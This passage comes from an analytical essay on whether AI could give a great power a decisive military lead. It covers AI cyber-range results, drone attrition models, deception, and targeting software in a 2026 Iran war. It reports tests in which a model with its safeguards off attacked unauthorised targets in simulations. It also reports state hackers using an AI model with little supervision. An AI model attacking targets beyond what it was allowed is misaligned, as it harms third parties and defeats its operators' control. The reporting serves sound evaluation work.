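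A few excellent cyber weapons cannot sustain a campaign of that length, because the enemy will probably learn to counter each one after its first use. Clark would save the best weapons for combat and build a large stock of "good enough" effects to use beforehand. An effect is good enough if it makes Chinese commanders doubt their sensors and work on a countermeasure. He complains that the American military still develops such tools one at a time, and he proposes a shared virtual test range where companies could try new ones against models of enemy systems.

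Clark does not mention AI, but AI could ease the shortage of skilled people, which is one obstacle to building a large stock of attacks. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Ablon and Bogart found in 2017 that turning a software flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average, and that the specialists' skills went out of date in about three years. If each attack occupies one person for three weeks, a team of 20 produces about 30 a month. If AI cut the work to three days, the same team could produce about 200 a month.

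The gain would be smaller if testing were the slowest step. Engineers who want to disable a Chinese radar need a copy or a good model of it to test their software.

### The Zero Energy test

The strongest evidence that AI can do this kind of work comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for its hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it and, unlike in earlier ranges, did not plant a way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without being told how.

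Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median times and costs for the two OpenAI models that succeeded. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

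The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

Progress during the year was very fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI found that it could not finish a second range built around industrial control equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers there, so the attempt did not really test it on the industrial ones. AISI reported that a newer version had completed both ranges by May.

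Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence about this one network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate there were below about 78 per cent, it would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. The result says less about other networks, and several of the conditions helped the models:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from carrying out attacks.
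- Protective software ran automatically, but no human or AI defenders watched the network or responded.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no login credentials.
- AISI had turned off some of the built-in Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation.

Other conditions may have made the test harder than real life, since Zero Energy had no forgotten old machines or careless employees. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it may be more secure than many live company networks. He also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest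 models could break into some British company networks on their own.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that use real software and hardware, at four levels of difficulty. The success rate rose from 14 per cent for Sol to 63 per cent for Astra on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite". OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", a rating for models that can, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating for both Astra models.

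These results show a large improvement in AI's ability to break into well-protected computers. For premise 1, the most important gap is that the tests had no defenders, because the premise is about an enemy who resists. A security team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and disconnect the machines it was using. The model might have hidden from the team, but AISI did not test that.

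The low price matters less to a great power than to a criminal, since a military cyber command could easily pay a hundred times as much. A great power gains more from running many attempts at once, whereas a human team can work on only a few networks at a time.

### From a break-in to a military effect

An attacker with administrative control of a company's computers has to solve several more problems to stop a missile battery from firing, and AI helps with some of them much more than others.

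The most important military systems are often isolated from the internet. An attacker may need a radio within range, a compromised supplier or an insider to reach them. The models in AISI's test, though, began with a network connection. AISI plans to test the next version of the range from both outside and inside the network, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

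Military equipment is also unusual, and general-purpose models learn from text and code that contain little about, say, a Chinese air defence command post. Many military systems run on commercial software, so what the models know is still useful. But an attacker who controls the operating system still needs to know which change will stop a missile from launching without alerting its crew. Stuxnet, the malicious software that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, depended on detailed knowledge of the plant, and its makers reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the same type.

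The cyberattack must also take effect at the right moment. Even a five-hour break-in is too slow for bombers already in the air, so the attacker has to get in beforehand and stay hidden, perhaps for months. Rosen and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Cyberwar’s New Frontier*, describe how attackers have had to weigh the value of keeping their access against the risk of exposure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) distinguishes individual engagements, which move at network speed, from campaigns and strategy, which move more slowly. A faster break-in does little to shorten the wait, because its length depends on when the war starts.

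The side effects of cyberattacks can be hard to control. In 2017 the NotPetya attack on Ukraine, which Western governments attributed to Russia, spread around the world and caused billions of dollars of damage, including to companies in Russia. AI agents could add to this risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which the model, with its cyber safeguards off, attacked unauthorised targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. A commander who wants to disable a radar network without affecting hospitals or the computers that control nuclear weapons has good reason to be wary of such an agent.

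Attackers may lose their access to a network once defenders discover them, because defenders can close the gap, restore their systems from backups and change how the network is built. Al Jazeera's *سلاح أمريكا السري الذي عطل دفاعات إيران* (2026) contrasts nuclear warheads, whose photographs can deter an enemy, with cyber weapons, which become useless once photographed.

Finally, the attacker needs to confirm the damage. If the air force can't be sure that an air-defence battery is disabled, it will probably bomb the battery anyway or send the bombers by a longer route, so the cyber operation will have saved little. Learning jammers have the same difficulty measuring their own effects. Cyber attackers are sometimes better off because they may be able to read the enemy's screens, but a defender who has discovered them can feed them false reports.

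Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of breaking in and then a 20 per cent chance that everything else goes right, so the operation succeeds 6 per cent of the time. If AI raises the chance of breaking in to 90 per cent, the success rate triples to 18 per cent, but few commanders would send bombers past a missile battery on those odds.

### The Viasat attack of 2022

Russia solved most of these problems at the start of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 24 February 2022, a cyber attack disabled tens of thousands of modems on a European satellite network belonging to the American company Viasat, whose customers included the Ukrainian armed forces. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia.

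The attackers had found a way in, understood the equipment and struck at nearly the ideal moment. The damage lasted because Viasat had to ship almost 30,000 replacement modems. The attackers had less control over side effects, and thousands of wind turbines in Germany lost the link their operators used to monitor them.

The military effect is much less clear. A senior Ukrainian cyber official first reported a huge loss of communications, then explained that the army had relied mainly on other lines and kept the satellite link as a backup. Starlink terminals began to arrive within days. Russian forces failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from the area about five weeks after the invasion began. Russia had carried out one of the most successful cyber attacks of any war without today's AI models, but the attack made no visible difference to the result of the campaign.

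### Cyber operations in the wars of 2026

American officials have been unusually open about cyber operations this year. During the January raid on Caracas, US Cyber Command cut off electricity and disabled air defence radars and handheld radios, according to Mail.ru's *TR*, a Russian summary of another outlet's report. According to the same article, Cyber Command also helped prevent Iran from firing surface-to-air missiles at the American aircraft that bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. One source said Cyber Command had found a weak point that could be used to disrupt the whole system. Another cautioned that such operations are extremely difficult against America's main adversaries, because they depend on finding a weak point of this kind.

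General Caine said that Cyber Command was among the "first movers" in the war on Iran and that it had disrupted communications and sensor networks. According to *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, he described continuous effects through the first 57 hours. He did not say which networks were disrupted, for how long, or how much the disruption contributed compared with bombs and jamming.

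Al Jazeera reports that cyber attacks also took several Iranian news agencies offline, and that the monitoring group NetBlocks measured Iran's internet traffic at 4 per cent of its normal level. The traffic figure is a poor measure of the attacks, because Iran's government has itself cut the country off from the internet in earlier crises.

Iran could still fire missiles at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf, whatever happened to its networks. The DoD Inspector General's report to Congress, *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), lists seven American service members killed in action and 417 wounded by the end of June. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 7 April, but hostilities were continuing when the reporting period ended. Developments in Iran seem to fit a pattern that RUSI identifies in Venezuela and Ukraine, where cyber effects mattered most at the start, when the attacker had more control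 over conditions and could do the most harm to the defender's coordination.

Iran answered with cyber attacks of its own, which hurt companies and civilians far from the forces bombing it. On 11 March a group that analysts link to the Iranian state erased nearly 80,000 devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company, according to The Cipher Brief's *Iran's Digital War Machine Targeting U.S. Infrastructure*. Ambulance crews in Maryland lost the system they used to send heart readings to hospitals. Other Iranian-linked hackers disrupted oil, gas and water sites, and some facilities had to switch to manual operation. Israel bombed a headquarters in Tehran that directed Iranian hacking, but the attacks continued, partly through Starlink connections.

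These accounts support the view that cyber operations can help an air campaign begin, but none of them attributes the cyber effects to AI, so they are not evidence for premise 1. Erica Lonergan, a researcher quoted in the Mail.ru article, also advises against drawing far-reaching conclusions from Iran and Venezuela about a confrontation with China.

### Attackers first, defenders later

Rosen and Kraprayoon expect AI to free attackers from the limits of human labour. They point to a campaign in late 2025 in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's technology against about 30 Western targets with little human supervision. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Rosen and Kraprayoon foresee agents that hide in many sectors of an economy for long periods, then delete enough data to stop much of the economy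 from functioning.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025) also argues that the best models are becoming expensive to run, and that this burdens defenders more than attackers because a defender has to check every system while an attacker can choose a few. If a thorough check costs $1,000 per system, a defender with 100,000 systems pays $100 million, while an attacker who picks 100 of them pays $100,000.

That asymmetry is smaller in war than in crime. A criminal can rob whichever company has the weakest defences, but a navy that needs a particular radar network to fail on a particular night has to break into that network. The defender can also guess which systems matter most and spend heavily on protecting them.

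On the opposing side, Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts short-term opportunities for attackers but a long-term advantage for defenders. This could happen if developers use AI to search their source code and remove flaws before any attacker sees the product. Each correction would then protect every user. A RAND study by Burdette and colleagues (2026), *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, includes cyber offence against cyber defence among the contests that AI could change. It advises the US military to look for uses of AI that build on cyber resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack and recover from it.

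CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was more guarded in 2025. It thought defenders could gain more than attackers if AI reliably did the tasks that now overwhelm them and if they kept up with the faster discovery of flaws, but said this was far from guaranteed. In an early sign of progress, two British pilot schemes have used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, though nobody knows how many remain.

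Both sides can be right because they are mostly describing different software. Attackers today search programs written years ago, while the long-term case for defenders applies best to programs not yet released. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, NCSC head Richard Horne attributes the expected rise in attacks to old weaknesses that AI can now find at much greater scale, not to new methods. Old weaknesses should become rarer as owners repair or replace their systems. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) compares the present with the late 1990s, when companies and governments connected their systems faster than they learned to secure them.

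Armed forces may take longer than companies to get through this period. The NCSC wants organisations to fix flaws within hours, but a navy cannot safely update a warship's software that quickly at sea, and it may keep the ship in service for thirty years.

A simple model of Clark's stock shows how the advantage could rise and fall. Suppose a country makes p effects a month, uses u of them, and loses a fraction f of its stock each month because the enemy happens to repair the flaws. The stock levels off at

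S = (p − u) / f

If a country adds 30 a month to its stock, uses 10 and loses 5 per cent of the stock, the stock levels off at 400. If AI then triples production to 90 a month while the enemy's repairs stay slow, the stock grows to about 950 after a year. If the enemy then adopts AI for defence and the monthly loss rises to 40 per cent, the stock falls to about 235 within six months and settles at 200. That is half of what the country had before AI, even though it still produces three times as much.

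The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a claim of decisive advantage depends so much on the transition. The leader would have to build up its stock and win the war before the rival had cleaned up its systems, and the leader's own old systems would be vulnerable in the meantime. The leader may have little time. Haigh, citing AISI, puts openly downloadable models four to six months behind the best ones and expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. A government that expects its stock to lose most of its value within months also has a reason to attack sooner.

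## From better weapons to won campaigns

Premise 2 is that better drones, jammers and cyber tools decide campaigns, not only individual battles. A campaign is a series of battles and movements with one large aim, such as taking an island or driving an army out of a province. An army can win its battles and still lose the campaign if it runs out of weapons, hits the wrong targets or fails to hold the ground it takes.

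In their RAND report, Burdette and colleagues divide warfare into four "building block" competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They call their assessment preliminary, but it is useful here because it covers whole forces instead of single weapons.

### Quantity against quality

In the report's central example, according to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, 950 cheaper drones defeat 300 fighters in an air battle, even though each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone.

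The result follows from Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. In this model, every surviving machine keeps destroying enemy machines at a steady rate. If F fighters and D drones are still flying, and each drone shoots down k fighters a minute, then

fighters lost per minute = k × D

drones lost per minute = 9k × F

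Dividing the second rate by the first gives the number of drones lost for each fighter lost, which is 9F/D. Adding up these losses over the whole battle shows that one quantity never changes:

D² − 9F²

At the start, D² is 950², or 902,500, and 9F² is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The difference is 92,500. When the last fighter goes down, F is zero, so D² must equal 92,500. That leaves about 304 drones.

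A larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets, so in this model a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to its quality. Three times as many drones therefore make up for fighters nine times as lethal, and 900 drones would have produced a draw.

Over this battle the fighters destroy 646 drones and lose all 300 of their own, an exchange ratio of just over 2 to 1. ScienceBlog says the fighters kill nine enemies for every one they lose, but that ratio holds only at the moment when the two sides have equal numbers.

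The factor of nine comes from Burdette and colleagues' estimate that in 1945 Germany's Me 262, the first jet fighter in service, was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang. They think this is probably about the largest advantage anyone can get over a sophisticated rival. But one pair of aircraft is weak evidence for a general limit. The model also leaves out the ways American pilots got around the jet's superiority, such as attacking it while it was taking off or landing.

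In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total. Burdette and colleagues think AI could reverse this. A robotic fighter needs no life support or ejection seat, and an air force can store it for years like a missile instead of flying it constantly to train pilots. They estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter costs about 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter like the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. For the price of 300 J-20s, an air force could buy about 1,400 of these drones. Under the square law, that many drones could match 300 fighters that were each 22 times as lethal. The 950 drones in the example would cost about as much as 200 J-20s.

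The onboard software need not add much to the price, because Ukraine's small models are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models (Gupta and Reddie, 2026, *The LLM Mirage*).

The savings could still disappear if air forces keep adding features. In 1979 the Pentagon official Norman Augustine found that the price of a new fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910, according to CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*. At that rate, a fixed budget buys a tenth as many aircraft after 20 years, so under the square law each must be 100 times as lethal to keep the fleet equally strong. Burdette and colleagues warn the Pentagon against loading every robotic aircraft with expensive equipment.

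### When the square law fails

The model assumes that every machine can attack from the first minute, finds a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last one, and stays equally lethal throughout. It also leaves out retreat, reinforcements and ammunition running out. The side with the drones has only 50 more of them than it needs for a draw, so a modest departure from these assumptions can reverse the result.

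| Change to the example | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| None | Drones | 304 |
| The drones arrive in two equal waves | Fighters | 200 |
| Jamming halves the drones' lethality | Fighters | 200 |
| 100 drones stay behind to guard their bases | Fighters | 99 |
| The fighters destroy nine drones for each loss throughout | Fighters | 194 |

If the drones come in two waves, the fighters can use all their strength against half of them at a time. This could easily happen over the Pacific, where drones would fly from scattered bases and faster fighters with longer-range missiles could choose when to engage.

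The drones that guard their bases are an example of virtual attrition, the fighting strength a force loses by taking precautions against a dangerous weapon. Longer routes and extra escorts have the same effect. *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, a study by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, counts virtual attrition, which a comparison of kills alone would leave out, as part of the value of superior weapons.

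The last row of the table follows Lanchester's linear law, which applies when a battle breaks up into duels, or when both sides fire into an area without seeing individual targets. A side's strength is then proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, and the side with the drones would need more than 2,700 of them to win.

Some departures from the model help the drones instead. If each fighter could shoot down only two drones before it had to land and rearm, the 300 fighters could destroy at most 600 in one sortie.

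The calculation shows that a large force of adequate machines can beat a small force of excellent ones if the larger force can concentrate. For premise 2, this means that a great power with better drones could lose to one with more of them. ScienceBlog's claim that the cheaper swarm wins "every time" is true only within the model.

### How one improvement passes through a kill chain

A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Every step has to work, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table gives invented numbers for a drone attack on a vehicle.

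| Situation | Find it | Reach it | Survive jamming | Damage it | Success | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio drone | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.8% | 21 |
| Drone with terminal guidance | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 18% | 6 |
| The same drone after the enemy adds decoys | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 5.4% | 19 |

Terminal guidance raises the drone's chance of surviving the jamming from 0.2 to 0.75, which is about as large as the change in hit rates that Ukrainian interviewees reported. This makes the whole attack nearly four times as likely to succeed. The enemy then cancels almost all of this gain by using decoys, which don't affect the drone's guidance.

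Even a drone that no jammer could affect would succeed only 24 per cent of the time in the second situation, because the other steps would fail as often as before. Multiplying the figures assumes that each one is the chance of success once the earlier steps have worked. In real fighting, a single cause, such as smoke, can make several steps fail.

Improving one step can still matter a great deal when the others already work well. During the Second World War, British controllers used a simple geometric rule called the Tizzy angle to plot the course of fighters towards German bombers. According to NDU Press (2026), part of the US National Defense University, the rule raised the interception rate to about 90 per cent and saved several minutes. It worked that well only when the controllers knew the bombers' altitude. Britain would have gained much less from the rule without radar stations and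 observers to find the bombers, and pilots who could shoot them down.

### Hiding from AI

AI can help an attacker with the first step by combining satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can. Some military writers expect armies will soon have nowhere to hide. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) counters this view by pointing to the growing use of generative AI to produce false radar, heat and sound signatures, which other machines mistake for real forces.

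Burdette and colleagues also think that AI could increase the fog of war, the uncertainty commanders face. They describe "fog of war machines", software that would plan deception for a whole army. It might schedule troop movements for when no satellite is overhead, direct decoy vehicles, generate false radio traffic and sometimes reveal a real unit to mislead the enemy. Armies have often left deception to a few talented amateurs, but software could make it a routine part of every operation.

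The idea appeared before the RAND report, in War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019). Edward Geist co-wrote that essay and is one of the report's seven authors, so the two sources are not independent. The essay suggests that an army could defeat software that detects fakes by adding the telltale flaws of a fake to its genuine radio traffic, which would make the enemy's examples of real messages unreliable.

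Part of the finder's difficulty is mathematical. To build one picture from several sensors, software has to work out which reports refer to the same vehicle. If three sensors each see the same ten vehicles, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports. ScienceBlog's summary stresses that combining such data is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly as the problem grows. This may be a modest obstacle in practice, because software can rule out most matches immediately, for instance when two reports are 50 kilometres apart, and a nearly optimal answer is often good enough.

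Missing information is a more serious limit. If a decoy looks the same as a missile launcher to every sensor, no amount of computing can tell them apart. Suppose an army has 100 launchers and 400 decoys, and the enemy's software recognises 90 per cent of the launchers. If it also mistakes 10 per cent of the decoys for launchers, it produces a list of 130 targets, 90 of them real. If better decoys raise that error rate to 50 per cent, the list grows to 290 targets, and if the enemy fires one missile at each, more than two-thirds of the missiles will be aimed at decoys.

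The defender has to pay for decoys. A decoy that fools a camera may fail against radar or a heat sensor, and after a few days the attacker may recognise one that never moves. The outcome probably depends on how much a convincing decoy costs compared with the missile wasted on it.

China's armed forces are already preparing to deceive an opponent's AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes training in which Chinese troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data into an opponent's systems. The troops also practise noticing when their own AI is wrong. Training is weaker evidence than performance in war, but it suggests that an American plan for defeating China should not assume that AI will give an accurate picture of the battlefield.

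### Orchestration software and command

Orchestration software is more likely to decide campaigns than any single drone, because it changes how a whole force fights. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people on one digital map. If a reconnaissance crew marks an enemy column on the map, other units can see it almost at once, and whichever has a suitable weapon in range can attack.

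One benefit is that fewer attacks go to waste. Suppose 20 drone crews each choose one of 20 vehicles at random. On average they will attack only about 13 different vehicles, because some crews pick the same one. If software gives each crew a different vehicle, they attack all 20, which is over 50 per cent more targets with the same number of drones.

Better coordination also helps a force attack all at once, which is an advantage under the square law. In the air battle above, 950 drones win if they attack together but lose if they attack in two waves. Software that brings scattered units to the same place at the same time could therefore help more than a better weapon.

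The third benefit is speed. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to confirm a target, 30 minutes to get approval and assign a weapon, and 10 minutes for the weapon to arrive. Cutting the middle step to a few seconds halves the total, which may be enough to hit a launcher before it moves. Further savings have to come from the other two steps.

CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* applies this reasoning to headquarters. The American staff system dates from Napoleon's time, and the study recommends smaller staffs that use AI to combine intelligence and propose actions in minutes instead of days. It also warns that relying on large central headquarters is dangerous because China plans to disrupt American command with cyber attacks, electronic warfare and long-range missiles.

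Burdette and colleagues think armed forces will keep mission command, in which senior officers set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them. They do not expect faster software to lead to a single commander who directs everything, or to swarms that decide for themselves. Headquarters and front-line units each know things the other does not. AI can help both make better use of what they know, but it does not remove this difference, especially when jamming interrupts the messages between them.

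China has traditionally kept command more centralised. A November 2025 RAND newsletter describes research on what would happen if China adopted mission command. The researchers think this could have a "dramatic effect" on a war with the United States, partly by making Chinese units more aggressive and less coordinated in a crisis. Changing who may give orders could therefore matter as much as new equipment.

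Delta offers only limited support for premise 2. It has not won the war for Ukraine, and its effect on the defence is hard to separate from those of Western weapons, Ukrainian tactics and Russian mistakes. Because units share one map, a false report that would once have misled one battalion can also mislead every other unit that uses the system. This makes orchestration software a more valuable target for an enemy who is good at deception.

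### Reasons to doubt a revolution

Military historians use the term "revolution in military affairs" for a change so large that forces which miss it can hardly compete. Daniels, in *The "AI RMA"*, divides such revolutions into four elements: new technology, new military systems built from it, new ways of operating and changes in organisation. Daniels found that American and Chinese military AI was more likely, in the near term, to complete an existing revolution than to start another. That revolution is "reconnaissance-strike", the combination of long-range sensors, precision weapons and the networks that connect them. The coalition used an early version against Iraq in 1991.

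A related CSET essay defends this way of thinking against readers who associate it with the 1990s, when enthusiasts promised that technology would lift the fog of war. Daniels wrote before the advances of the past two years, so some of that near term has already passed. But much of what armies have done with AI since then fits the description. Maven and Delta mostly help sensors and weapons work together faster. Organisation also seems to be lagging behind technology in the United States. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks to adoption.

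Completing an old revolution could still decide a campaign. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is perhaps the best historical evidence for premise 2. France was a great power with about as many tanks as Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour. But Germany concentrated its tanks in divisions with their own infantry, artillery and engineers. It also equipped the tanks with radios and supported the divisions from the air. France signed an armistice six weeks after the invasion began.

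The German army's lead lay mainly in how it organised and commanded its weapons, the kind of lead Petraeus and Flanagan expect from autonomous formations. French mistakes and some luck also contributed. A year later, Germany used similar methods to win huge battles in the Soviet Union but failed to defeat it, because the Soviet army had room to retreat and reserves to replace its losses.

Germany's success was also an example of combined arms, the use of different kinds of forces together so that an enemy who protects himself against one becomes exposed to another. For example, infantry can shelter from artillery in trenches, but while they keep their heads down they cannot easily stop advancing tanks. Drones fit this pattern in Ukraine, where minefields slow vehicles or force them onto a few routes, making them easier for drones to find and hit. Anyone who assessed the drones alone would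 credit them with some of the mines' effect.

In the 1950s the US Army gave up much of this balance for a theory about future war. It reorganised each division into five small "battle groups" that were supposed to survive on a nuclear battlefield. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the Army found that these Pentomic divisions could not keep fighting for long and that their scattered command posts could not direct them properly. The change took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the missions it actually had. An army that replaced most of its artillery and infantry with drones would take a similar risk, because the enemy might then find a good defence against drones.

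*Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that Western countries, partly because of cultural bias, have invested too much in the belief that unmanned systems will dominate future wars and thought too little about the need for large numbers of soldiers. The essay explains war through fear, honour and interest, the three motives Thucydides identified. If people fight for these reasons, destroying their machines may not make them stop.

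This is a strong objection to a war plan that ends when the enemy's drones are gone. It's weaker as an estimate of what drones can do, since the essay draws on history and political theory rather than analysis of particular systems. Machines can replace some soldiers, as the all-robot attack near Kharkiv suggested, but holding a city for months and governing its people is much harder for a machine than capturing a trench.

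### What striking speed achieved against Iran

The war on Iran is the largest test so far of AI in targeting. Maven began in 2017 as a tool for searching drone footage. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it now combines satellite images with other intelligence, compares the available weapons and presents commanders with options. Palantir builds the system, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that cutting the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

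American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days, writes Patricia Brennan, a serving Air Force officer, in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get threat warnings to cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. With the old delay, an aircraft could easily have flown into danger before the warning arrived.

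AI's contribution to the first day's strikes is harder to judge. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But the United States had watched Iran's bases and missile sites for years, so it must already have had much of the information. The average then fell to about 320 targets a day. If Maven could still process 1,000 a day, something else was limiting the pace, such as the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

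Whether the campaign succeeded depends on which aims it is judged against. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. President Trump had announced wider aims, from destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*).

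Iran's missile force was far from destroyed. American intelligence assessments from early May found that Iran still had about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers and pre-war missile stockpile, according to The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). It had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile facilities and to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. The White House rejected the assessments and said Iran's military had been "crushed".

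The main reason was that American planners had too few bunker-busting bombs to destroy all the hardened sites, so they tried to seal many of the entrances instead, according to i24NEWS's *US intelligence assesses Iran retains 70% of prewar missile stockpile*. Iran reopened most of them. The weak step in this kill chain was damaging the targets, and finding them faster could not make up for that.

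In July the United States bombed the Hormuz area for two more weeks. Cooper then told the White House that the strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack shipping but that the designated targets were "mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report cited in *CENTCOM chief advised halt of Iran strikes due to 'exhausted' targets* (Güngör, 2026). General Caine warned that air-defence interceptors were running low. Covering the same story, the Ukrainian news site NV reported that about a fifth of the original campaign's targets remained, but hitting them would have meant returning to full-scale war. Trump suspended the strikes.

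By mid-November American intelligence put Iran's stock at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half of what it had before the war, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by the Israeli news site ynet. Officials admitted that the exact number was hard to track, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. The first day's strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son succeeded him. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that used the strait, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

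Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Targeting software helps an air force hit more targets, but it does not address whether hitting them will make the enemy give in. This is a criticism of the strategy more than the software, which former officials said had largely worked as intended.

Speed also gives people less time to catch mistakes. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, though the Pentagon has not published its findings. If one target in a hundred is wrong, an air force that strikes 1,000 a day hits ten wrong targets daily. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor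 that the biggest risk is failing to check the results afterwards. That failure would also hurt the campaign, because planners who do not know what their strikes achieved cannot choose the next targets well.

Nobody can know exactly how much difference Maven made to the war. Without it, the United States might have hit fewer targets, lost more aircraft or needed more weeks to do the same damage. The United States chose not to invade, so the war tested whether fast bombing alone could impose American terms. Iran was far weaker and had no nuclear weapons, which should have made it an easier case than a great power. American planners held back some of their bunker-busting bombs in case they needed them for a harder war, against China or North Korea.

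## Whether a rival could counter or copy the lead in time

Premise 3 is that even a rival great power, with its own engineers, factories and spies, cannot counter or copy the leader's new systems in time. Such a rival has more options than Iran, which could do little about American targeting software except hide, dig and rebuild.

### The usable window

The usable window is the period when the leader has a new capability in wide use and the rival still has no effective answer:

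usable window = rival's time to counter or copy − leader's time to field widely

The leader's time to equip its forces and the rival's time to counter both start when the leader reveals the capability, usually by using it in combat. Suppose the rival needs three months to develop a counter and get it to its troops. If the leader equips most of its forces in one month, it has two months to use its advantage. If equipping them takes a year, it has no such period, because the rival's counter arrives nine months before the leader is ready.

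A two-month lead can be enough, since Germany defeated France in six weeks. But the troops, supplies and plans for a whole campaign have to be ready when the lead begins.

A leader can cut its fielding time to almost nothing by building thousands of the new weapons in secret and using them all at once. But nobody will have tried them against the real enemy, so premise 1 will not get a real test until the first day of the war. Armies already at war usually try a new weapon in small numbers and improve it before ordering more, which lets the enemy see it early.

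### Three ways a lead can end

A rival can find a technical way to stop the new system from working, or it can copy the system. It can also solve the same problem in a different way, so that the leader's advantage no longer matters much.

#### Technical counters in the Second World War

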